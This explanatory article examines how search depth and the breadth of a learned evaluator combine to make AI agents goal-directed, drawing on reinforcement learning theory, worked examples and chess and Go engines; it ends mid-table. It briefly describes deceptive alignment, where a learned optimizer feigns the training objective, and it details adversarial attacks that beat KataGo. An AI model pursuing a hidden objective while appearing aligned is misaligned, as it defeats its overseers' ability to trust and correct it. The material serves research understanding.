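# How lookahead depth and evaluator generality combine to produce goal-directedness

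## Lookahead, evaluators and what it means to pursue a goal

Goal-directedness is the tendency of an agent (a person, animal or machine that chooses actions) to bring about a particular outcome. Many agents do this by combining search with judgement. They work through the consequences of a few possible actions, stop well before the final outcome, and estimate how good the resulting situations are. Chess programs, many robot controllers and sometimes people choose actions this way. Search and judgement can each make up for weakness in the other, so AI safety researchers disagree about how much search an agent needs to count as pursuing a goal.

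Someone packing a car for a holiday uses both search and evaluation. They imagine putting the big suitcase in first and the cool box on top of it, then stop and judge whether the remaining space would fit the other bags. Imagining the placements is the search. The *evaluator* is whatever scores a situation or plan where the search stops, which here is the person's judgement of the remaining space. In a machine, the evaluator may be a formula, a learned estimate of future reward, a separate network that predicts human ratings (a reward model), or a language model's own judgement.

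*Lookahead depth* is how many steps of future action and consequence an agent works through before it chooses. The packer's depth is two. The number depends on whether a step means packing a whole suitcase or making one movement of the arm, for example, so depths can only usefully be compared within the same task.

*Evaluator generality* is the range of situations and goals over which the evaluator's scores are right. An evaluator can be accurate in familiar situations without being general. For example, someone who has packed the same hatchback for ten summers may judge its boot space to the centimetre but judge badly in a new situation, such as packing a rented van. The goal can also change while the car stays the same. If the children want the picnic things within reach at the first stop, being good at judging whether everything fits doesn't help the packer judge what will come out first.

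The backgammon program TD-Gammon may be highly accurate without being very general, which its match results would not reveal. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the program plays superbly but may blunder in positions that never arise in expert games, and these could be a large share of all positions.

### What a value function stores

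In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, a *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps situations to actions. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a situation. A *world model* predicts what happens after each action. An agent that searches needs either a world model or the actual rules of the game. Finding a world model inside a network does not settle how the network chooses actions because, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out, many networks may combine one with miscellaneous heuristics.

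"Total future reward" usually gives later rewards less weight. If the agent receives rewards $R_{t+1}, R_{t+2}, \dots$, its return is $R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Write $v_*(s)$ for the highest expected return that any policy can get from situation $s$. The Bellman relation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties each such value to its neighbours: the value of a situation equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, for whichever action makes this sum largest. In symbols,

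$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

where $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ with reward $r$.

Suppose an agent knows $v_*$ exactly. It looks one step ahead, computes the sum for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. Because $v_*(s')$ already includes all the reward that the best play would collect from $s'$ on, the agent chooses as well as if it had followed every branch to the end. Replacing $v_*(s')$ with its own right-hand side turns the formula into a two-step search, and doing so again gives three steps, but the value on the left and the best first actions stay the same. An agent that stores a value for every action in every situation (the function $q_*$) can skip even the single step, so it doesn't need a world model.

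Depth alone is therefore a poor measure of *foresight*, which is how far ahead consequences affect a choice, whether the agent finds them by searching or its evaluator already accounts for them. A one-step agent with a perfect value function and $\gamma$ close to 1 has much more foresight than an agent that searches ten steps and scores every end point as zero, because nothing after the tenth step affects the second agent's choice. Foresight also depends on the discount, since at $\gamma = 0$ even a perfect value function includes only the next reward.

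Nobody knows $v_*$ for large problems. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimate that a computer would need thousands of years to solve the Bellman equation for it. Practical agents instead expand the right-hand side of the equation for a few steps into a branching tree and put estimated values at the ends of the branches, which is the packer's method. Looking more steps ahead can reduce the effect of errors in those estimates.

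Even an exact $v_*$ is correct only for the reward and rules it was computed for. If the reward moves, the one-step agent keeps heading for the old location until it learns new values. An agent that searches with an accurate world model and an accurate description of the new reward can change course at once, if the reward lies within its search depth.

### Coherence, transfer and retargeting

Calling an agent goal-directed can mean several things, and an agent may pass a test for one while failing another.

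*Coherence* is the degree to which an agent's choices, including its errors, fit one goal across occasions. An experimenter can test for it by repeating a task and checking whether the agent's mistakes vary randomly or tend in one direction. However, any behaviour fits some goal if the goal can be as complicated as the behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A useful test therefore has to specify a fairly simple goal beforehand.

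*Transfer* is continued competent pursuit of a goal when the situation differs from training. The same paper describes a hypothetical agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. When put in mazes with blue doors and red objects, it may go to the blue doors, go just as reliably to the red objects, or wander about. If it goes to the red objects, it has kept its skill at navigating but is not pursuing the goal its trainers intended. Its behaviour is still coherent, so anyone testing for transfer has to specify which goal they are testing.

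*Retargeting* means giving an agent a new goal that it pursues with its existing abilities. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) distinguishes this from robustness, the ability to reach the same end despite disturbances. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but no tiny change to the ball or the valley will make it settle somewhere else. Changing a few memory registers in a robot that moves a vase is enough to make it move the vase to a different spot. Trees are in between. They keep growing upwards after losing a branch, but changing the shape of their leaves would require editing the genetic code in every cell. Flint adds that robustness depends on what is disturbed. The robot can cope with a shifted vase but may stop working after a small change to its own circuits.

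On this account, an agent with little search and a narrow evaluator could be highly coherent in familiar situations. Transfer to new situations requires either scores that remain accurate there or a search deep enough to reach outcomes the agent can score. Retargeting requires scores for a goal the agent may never have pursued.

### Does training produce search?

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is a search of this kind, over network weights. If training produces a model that is also an optimizer, that model is called a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). Developers choose the training objective but do not directly choose the model's own objective, and the two need to agree only on the training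 data. In the extreme case, deceptive alignment, the model acts as though it shared the training objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents mesa-optimizers in much this way, and counts next-word prediction among the kinds of training that could produce them.

Why would training do this? One reason the 2019 paper gives is variety. Suppose an environment has $N$ different instances, each needing its own policy, and training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a model that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$ of them. Training spreads the remainder over all the instances, while the model can direct its own search entirely at the instance in front of it. The best choice is

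$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If each further bit of search ability takes more training than the last, the maximum lies where $f'(x) = N$, if the training budget allows. At that point, one more bit of search ability takes $N$ bits of training. The best amount of search is very small with two instances and large with millions. The paper calls this a toy model. Its other main argument is that search can be more compact. A list of every turning in a long maze is longer than a short program that solves any maze, so a training process that favours simple models might find the program even if it is trained on only one maze. A penalty on running time would instead favour heuristics worked out in advance.

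In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) expects trained systems to contain a search process that takes any of a broad class of goals as input and returns a plan. Hard problems break into subproblems, and a process that accepts any goal can call itself on each of them, which is more compact than separate machinery for every case. People planning a trip to the shops find the tightest constraint, usually the calendar, solve for that, and fit the choice of shop around it, rather than listing whole trips and scoring them. Ignoring most of the constraints at first is a general way to make heuristics, and Wentworth argues that the resulting heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a person short of time does well to pick the time slot first, whether they are arranging a meeting or going to see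 a film.

If so, retargeting should be easy. An earlier post of Wentworth's, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), proposes aligning an AI by finding its inner search and pointing it at a better goal. A commenter gave the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search would work just as well for keeping as many pawns as possible, but the specialised heuristics that make it fast are for winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. This seems a strong objection for engines of that type. The difficulty is in the evaluator, whose scores are right for only one goal. Wentworth's answer, that a general system can generate new heuristics, assumes that the evaluator can generalise across goals.

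Ivan Vendrov disputes the compactness argument itself in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, works within a fixed budget of computation and memory for each answer. Search uses part of that budget, which could instead go to running a better policy, and Vendrov sees little evidence that gradient descent favours short programs enough to make up for this. He allows for exceptions, such as randomised mazes that offer no shortcuts. The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. Vendrov uses it for a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best, while Wentworth uses it for general problem-solving by any method, and *Searching for Search* (2022) concedes that nobody has a clear account of what search is. But some of the disagreement was substantive, since Vendrov wrote under Wentworth's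 post that the argument from general-purpose heuristics had moved him substantially towards expecting inner search, though he still rejected the compactness argument.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) offers a more useful division. *Direct optimization* computes a response to the present situation, as a tree search does. *Amortised optimization* uses a lot of computation beforehand to learn a mapping from situations to solutions, and then needs little to produce each answer. With more computing time, a direct optimizer can find solutions far from anything it has done before, whereas an amortised one depends on how well its learned mapping generalises. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid, mostly amortised, because amortisation saves so much computation. An agent's search is direct optimization, and its learned evaluator is amortised. Training can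 also transfer foresight from the search to the evaluator. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) uses "internalization" for training a network to do in far fewer steps what it first did in many. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose network learned from the results of its own computationally intensive searches.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what training finds. It analyses a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on to targets in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in search procedure, but it learned to store its planned moves in particular channels of its memory, extend them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prune paths that run into obstacles. Erasing the contents of the 59 plan channels cut the share of levels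 solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. So ordinary training can produce something close to planning. However, Sokoban is nearly the kind of task for which Vendrov had made an exception, and this network is recurrent, so it runs the same layers repeatedly and has time to revise a plan.

Most language models are transformers, which pass through a fixed stack of layers for each word, and Millidge thought a fixed pass without recurrence left little room for powerful inner search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) weaken that objection in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. They prove that a transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can search a network of linked points with a lookahead of $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 2 steps at three layers and 129 at ten. This proof shows that weights capable of such a search exist. Their result about learning covers two-layer models trained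 on written-out examples of search, so it leaves open whether a model would learn to search without such examples.

Even if we settled that, we still wouldn't know when an agent pursues a goal consistently. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

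## A worked example: agents with different lookahead on one small map

In this example, every move on a small map is one-way. Moving left from the start gives a prize of 2 and ends the run. Moving right leads into a corridor with no side exits. On that route, the first three moves, including the move right, give nothing, and the fourth gives a prize of 10 and ends the run. Prizes are discounted by a factor of 0.9 for every move after the first, so from the start the large prize is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, and going right is better.

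The corridor cells are numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the order an agent reaches them. Their correct values are 8.1, 9 and 10, because an agent in cell 3 collects the prize on its next move and the value is multiplied by 0.9 for each cell further back.

Four agents face this map, all with an accurate world model. Two are "bare", meaning they have no learned values and score every cell where their search stops as zero. The bare one-step agent compares 2 with 0 and goes left. The bare four-step agent searches as far as the prize and goes right. The other two agents have learned values. One searches one step and computes $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$, and the other searches three steps and computes $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, so both also go right. An observer could not distinguish the three agents that go right until something on the map changed.

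| Map | Best first move | Bare, 1 step | Bare, 4 steps | Values, 1 step | Values, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right (7.29) | left | right | right | right |
| Pit on the third move | left (2) | left | left | right | left |
| Large prize worthless | left (2) | left | left | right | right |
| Large prize on the sixth move | right (5.90) | left | left | right | right |
| Overrated side passage | right (7.29) | left | right | right | passage |

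### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a pit has opened in the corridor, so that the third move along it ends the run with no reward. The world model includes the pit, but the values were learned before it opened. The three-step and four-step agents both search far enough to find the pit, so they take the 2. The one-step agent with values still computes 7.29 from the old value of cell 1 and goes right. Its search doesn't reach the pit until it is in cell 2, and by then it can't turn back. The bare one-step agent also gets the 2, but only because it goes left whatever the corridor contains.

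In the next version of the map, the pit is filled in and the large prize is worthless. The agents have an up-to-date description of the rewards, but their learned values predate the change. The bare four-step agent finds that the fourth move now earns nothing and switches to the left. The three-step agent with values stops searching in cell 3, one move short of the change, so it uses the old value of 10 and goes right. The one-step agent with values also goes right. Psychologists use the same kind of change, called devaluation, to test whether animals and people search or rely on stored values.

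An agent that keeps learning will eventually correct stale values. Suppose that after each move the agent replaces the value of the cell it left with the reward it received plus 0.9 times the value of the cell it entered. The first wasted trip then corrects only cell 3, the second corrects cell 2 and the third corrects cell 1. The one-step agent relies on cell 1, so it makes three wasted trips. The three-step agent relies on cell 3, so it makes only one, which shows that a longer search can help an agent adapt sooner even when it is too short to reach the change.

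In the next case, the prize is 10 again, but the corridor is longer, so the agent reaches the prize on the sixth move. Going right is now worth $0.9^5 \times 10 = 5.90$. The bare four-step agent scores the end point of its search as zero, so it takes the 2. Searching deeper would fix this, but going right is the better choice as long as the prize is at most 16 moves away, so a bare agent would need 16 steps of search to handle every such case. If each cell had two exits, that search would cover 65,536 routes. With learned values that follow the general rule (a factor of 0.9 for each further move to the prize), an agent gets the correct 5.90 after searching one step.

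An agent that had memorised one number per cell would also go right on the longer map, because cell 1 would keep its old value of 8.1, but this would be luck. If the left prize were 7 instead of 2, going left would be better on the longer map, and the memorised values would still give 7.29 for going right. The two sets of values are equally accurate on the original map, but only the ones that generalise over distance are accurate on both.

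The final variant adds a long, empty side passage leading out of the start of the original map. The learned values correctly rate the passage's first two cells at zero but wrongly rate the third at 20. The one-step agent looks only at the first cell, so it goes right as before. The three-step agent reaches the third cell, computes $0.9^3 \times 20 = 14.58$ and sets off down the passage, losing the 7.29 it would otherwise have earned. The extra search does harm here because it brings a wrongly rated cell within the agent's reach.

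### Why search tends to find overrated situations

A search picks the end point with the highest score, and high scores are more likely than others to be overestimates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this effect for $n$ equally good options whose scores have independent errors, spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The errors average zero, but the highest score is too high by $\varepsilon\,(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. That is a third of $\varepsilon$ with two options, and $0.78\,\varepsilon$ with the eight end points of a three-step search with two exits per cell.

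Discounting has the opposite effect, because errors further away count for less at the start. On a map with two exits per cell and a discount factor of 0.9, the average overestimate at the start grows from $0.30\,\varepsilon$ with one step of lookahead to $0.58\,\varepsilon$ with four, then shrinks to $0.12\,\varepsilon$ with twenty.

An overestimate does no harm in a single choice between equally good options. It does more harm during learning, when the inflated score of one situation becomes the training target for the situation before it. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot with five possible actions to steer around an obstacle to a goal. In one version, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1. Even the best-performing learning method failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98.

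In the 1980s, researchers found artificial board games in which searching deeper led to worse moves, which is called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports the same effect in another family of artificial games, using a search method that averages the scores along each line of play instead of taking the best. It also describes earlier work by Nau and colleagues, who found the effect strongest when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluator uses only a few distinct scores. The side passage has the second feature, since a cell rated 20 is next to one rated 0. In most real games, neighbouring positions are closer in value. Nau and colleagues found the pathology in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but not widely, and *Learning to Play* (2026),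 a book on reinforcement learning and games, also describes it as infrequent in practice.

### A bound on the loss

Even if an agent's world model is exact, errors in its learned values can reduce its return, but only by a bounded amount. Let $e$ be the largest error in any value, and let the loss be the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) gives a short proof for one step of search. Let $L$ be the agent's greatest loss from any situation, and consider the situation where it occurs. If the agent chose action $b$ when $a$ was best, $b$ must have scored at least as high as $a$. Each score is off by at most $\gamma e$, so even with perfect play afterwards $b$ is worse than $a$ by at most $2\gamma e$. The agent may make more mistakes after $b$, but it can lose at most $L$ from the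 next situation, which is discounted to $\gamma L$. Therefore $L \leq 2\gamma e + \gamma L$, which gives $L \leq 2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$.

The extension to $h$ steps uses a fact that Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out. Searching $h$ steps leads to the same choice as searching one step with better values, which come from applying the right-hand side of the Bellman relation $h-1$ times. Each application shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$. The best of several scores that are all within $e$ of the truth is itself within $e$ of the true best, and the discount then multiplies that error by $\gamma$. Putting $\gamma^{h-1}e$ in place of $e$ gives

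$$L \leq \frac{2\gamma^h e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 1$, the loss is at most 18 for one step of search, 6.97 for ten and 2.43 for twenty. The one-step bound is uninformative for the corridor map, where no agent can lose more than 7.29. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible error on every move, forever. On this map, the one-step agent goes right unless the value of cell 1 is too low by more than 5.88. The three-step agent can tolerate an error of up to 7.26 in the value of cell 3, so depth helps here.

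The side passage is consistent with the bound. With $e = 20$, the bound falls from 360 at one step of lookahead to about 292 at three, while the actual loss rises from 0 to 7.29. Deeper search lowers the worst possible loss but can still increase the loss on a particular map.

The guarantee depends on $e$, the largest error anywhere, not the average error. If one training visit in a thousand was to the overrated cell and all the other values were exact, the average error over those visits would be 0.02, but $e$ would still be 20. An evaluator that is accurate on average in training but isn't general can therefore have a very large $e$. If nothing limits how wrong the values can be in new situations, the bound gives no guarantee at any depth. Singh and Yee also point out that nobody can compute $e$ directly without knowing the correct values.

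Knowing the average error helps only if the search stays among familiar situations. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), which analyses games where players move at the same time, multiplies the discount $\gamma^h$ by a coverage factor when only the average error is known. This factor is large when the search ends in situations that were rare in the data used to compute the average. If the factor grows with depth faster than $\gamma^h$ shrinks, searching deeper weakens the guarantee.

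According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long enough search is optimal however large the value errors are, if there are finitely many situations and actions and the discount factor is below 1. However, the search might have to be very long. On a map with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent needs 29 steps to bring the bound down to 1 if $e = 1$, 57 if $e = 20$ and 94 if $e = 1{,}000$. With two exits per cell, each extra step doubles the number of routes.

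A small loss also doesn't mean that the agent nearly reached its goal, as Singh and Yee warn. With the large prize on the 16th move, going right is worth 2.06. An agent that takes the prize worth 2 instead loses only 0.06 but never reaches the large prize.

### Errors in the world model

So far the world model has been exact. Suppose it predicts a pit on the third move where there is none, while the learned values are correct. The three-step and four-step agents now take the 2 and lose 5.29. The one-step agent with learned values goes right and collects the large prize. This is the reverse of the earlier pit example, and deeper search does worse here because it relies on more of the model's predictions.

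Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, derived a bound that includes both kinds of error. Let $m$ be the largest error in the probabilities that the world model gives for the next situation, $R$ the largest reward and $V$ the largest value. If the search itself is perfect, then

$$L \leq \frac{2}{1-\gamma^h}\left[\,m\left(R\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} t\,\gamma^t + h\,\gamma^h V\right) + \gamma^h e\,\right]$$

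The last term shrinks with depth, as before, but the sum grows because errors in predicted moves accumulate. The denominator contains $\gamma^h$ because in the proof the agent makes all $h$ moves before it searches again, so results for more than one step can't be compared with the earlier figures. With $R = V = 10$, $e = 1$ and a model error of 1%, the bound is 19.8 at one step, 7.9 at five, 9.4 at ten and 13.3 at twenty. The best depth is five steps, and it rises to about 19 if the model error falls to 0.1%.

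The same pattern appears when an agent has to estimate its world model from limited data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, generated 1,000 random problems with ten situations and two actions each, and built models from 5 to 50 short runs. They planned with various discount factors and judged the resulting policies with a factor of 0.99. A discount factor $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ moves. On average, the best planning discount was below 0.65, a horizon of less than three moves, although the 0.99 used for judging corresponds to about 100. The best discount rose with more data.

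Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With a planning discount of zero and known rewards, the only policy that can be optimal, barring ties, is to take the largest immediate reward. As the discount approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in problems of this size could be optimal, depending on how the world works. With more candidates, a poor policy is more likely to look best because of accidents in the data. They also tested a tree search that had an exact simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

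More recent planners show a similar trade-off. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a planner with a learned value at the end of its search did much better with five steps than with one, but ended up no better with nine than with five. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the depth of search through a learned world model on four simulated control tasks, and the best depth on each was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual six.

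Designers can adjust search depth to suit the model's accuracy. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, begin training with one step of search and add more as the model improves. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) learns how quickly the model's errors build up around each situation and sets the depth there accordingly.

But one-step accuracy may be a poor guide to how deep an agent can usefully search. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model on a single task, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst for reaching distant goals, possibly because its sharper predictions led the planner to commit to extreme actions. However, the versions also differed in how much past information they used, and three versions are too few to separate the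 two explanations.

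## Chess and Go engines: deep search in a single game

Chess and Go engines search deeply, examining thousands or millions of positions before each move, but their evaluators can score positions in only one game. Most also have a perfect world model, because the rules fix what every move does. Their mistakes therefore come from the evaluator or the limits of the search. MuZero is an exception because it learns its own model.

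### Two ways to search a game

An engine has to allow for an opponent who wants the opposite result. In *minimax* search, it works through moves and replies to some depth, and the evaluator scores the positions at the ends of the tree (leaves). The engine then works backwards, giving each position the highest score among the positions that can follow if it is the engine's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. Suppose move A allows replies that lead to scores of +5 and −1, while move B allows replies that lead to +1 and +2. A can lead to the best leaf, but the opponent would choose the reply that leads to −1, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +1.

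*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same answer while examining fewer positions. If the engine has already scored B at +1, it can stop searching A as soon as it finds the reply that scores −1, since no other reply can raise A's score. *Learning to Play* explains that the chess engine Stockfish follows this design.

*Monte Carlo tree search* doesn't search every move to a similar depth. It grows its tree one position at a time and concentrates on promising moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version in AlphaGo Zero, whose single network outputs both a policy (a probability for each move) and a value (an estimate of who will win). Each round of the search has four steps:

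1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, always taking the move with the largest $Q + U$. $Q$ is the average value that the search has found after that move so far. $U$ is a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the move's probability under the policy and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it.
2. Expansion: on reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it.
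3. Evaluation: the network gives the new position a value, and gives each move from it a probability.
4. Backup: the program includes the new value in the average $Q$ of every move on the path, and adds one to each $N$.

Suppose one move has a probability of 0.6, has been tried nine times and averages 0.2, while another has a probability of 0.3 and has not been tried, so its average starts at zero. If the bonus is exactly $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the move's probability and $N$ is the number of times it has been tried, the totals are 0.26 and 0.30, so the search tries the second move next. When the search ends, the program favours the moves it tried most often.

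This kind of search has no single depth, because it follows some lines much deeper than others. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of search rounds per move. More visits usually make the lookahead deeper, but not proportionally.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself with 1,600 visits per move. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to reduce

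$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the network's value for a position, $z$ is the eventual result, $\mathbf{p}$ holds the network's move probabilities and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds those that the search produced. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The network thus learned to predict the results of its own searches, and the better network then made the next searches stronger. This only works if the search finds something new. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that cheap searches may mostly repeat the network's first preferences and so teach it little.

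### How much strength comes from search

Silver and colleagues also tested the finished network without any search, playing its most probable move each time. Its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program at five seconds per move. On this scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. Yet it rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. The network had learned from deep searches and could therefore play strong Go without searching, but search still made it much stronger.

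In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search-based evaluation a network could learn. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, which gave about 15 billion scores. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. It plays the move with the highest prediction, so it is close to the agent with a stored $q_*$ that needs no lookahead. Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Memorising positions cannot explain this rating, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

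Against other programs the transformer was weaker, with a rating of 2,299 in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move that it had used to produce the training data, rated 2,711. The tournament also included AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that plays several games, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same type:

| Engine | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 visits |
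|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

An engine with only a value network looks one step ahead, because it must compare the positions after each legal move. Playing this way, Leela was nearly as strong as AlphaZero with 400 visits. A better evaluator could therefore replace most of the search, at least in games between these programs. Even with Leela's strong value network, though, search still added 440 points.

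Search helps partly by checking the network's choice of move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the winning move emerges in a Leela network's middle layers, but the network's final output is a different move. When the engine searches 2,048 positions, it solves 99.1% of these puzzles. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives another reason such networks play worse without search. They were trained on games by players that searched, and a weaker player without search reaches different positions, where what the network learned may not apply.

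The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data scored every forced checkmate at 100%, whether it took three moves or thirteen, so many moves looked equally good. The transformer sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, and could end up drawing or even losing. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had predicted scores above 99%, so the program's games against people and other engines included a little search. The problem shows that accurate scores are not always enough for coherence. An agent also needs scores that distinguish progress from delay, or some way of sticking to a plan.

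*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards of different sizes and tested saved versions with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, ten times more computation in training made up for about 15 times less in search, until the tree was down to one position.

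Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. If training takes $T$ computation and all the program's future searches would take $S$, ten times as much training changes the total from $T + S$ to $10T + S/15$. This saves computation only if $S$ is more than about $9.6T$. Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily, and suggests the key difference is that a search has to improve play in just one position, while training has to improve it across all of them. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model relies on the same difference.

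### How current engines divide the work

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both evaluators and searches have improved. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish's evaluator was then a handwritten formula. Its developers have since replaced the formula with a small, fast neural network, removing the last handwritten part in Stockfish 16.1.

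Stockfish still relies on examining huge numbers of positions. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and it adjusts its evaluator's scores using patterns found during the search. Leela uses a larger, slower network with Monte Carlo tree search. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the policy of one of Leela's transformer networks, playing without search, was 270 points stronger than that of its best older convolutional network.

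The two approaches have also partly merged. The developers of Stockfish 19 trained its evaluator on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network, so Stockfish now combines very fast search with judgements learned from a slower evaluator. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish also won the Top Chess Engine Championship that month, beating a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41.

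### Beating a superhuman Go program

Ratings measure how an engine does against ordinary opponents, and are based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an opponent that breaks this assumption. They targeted KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which uses Monte Carlo tree search and learned by playing against itself.

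A second program, the adversary, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions that used more search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost every game.

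The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version and found the *cyclic attack*. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Finding this attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Humans can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot online.

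More search made KataGo harder to beat, but not by much. Without search it lost all 1,000 games. It lost 97.3% with 4,096 visits, enough to make it much stronger than any human in normal play. It lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is clear. Ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

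### Attempts to repair the evaluator

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* First, they attacked newer versions of KataGo that had more of this special training. Second, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat it. Third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer trained from scratch, to see whether the network's design caused the vulnerability.

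| Program under attack | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
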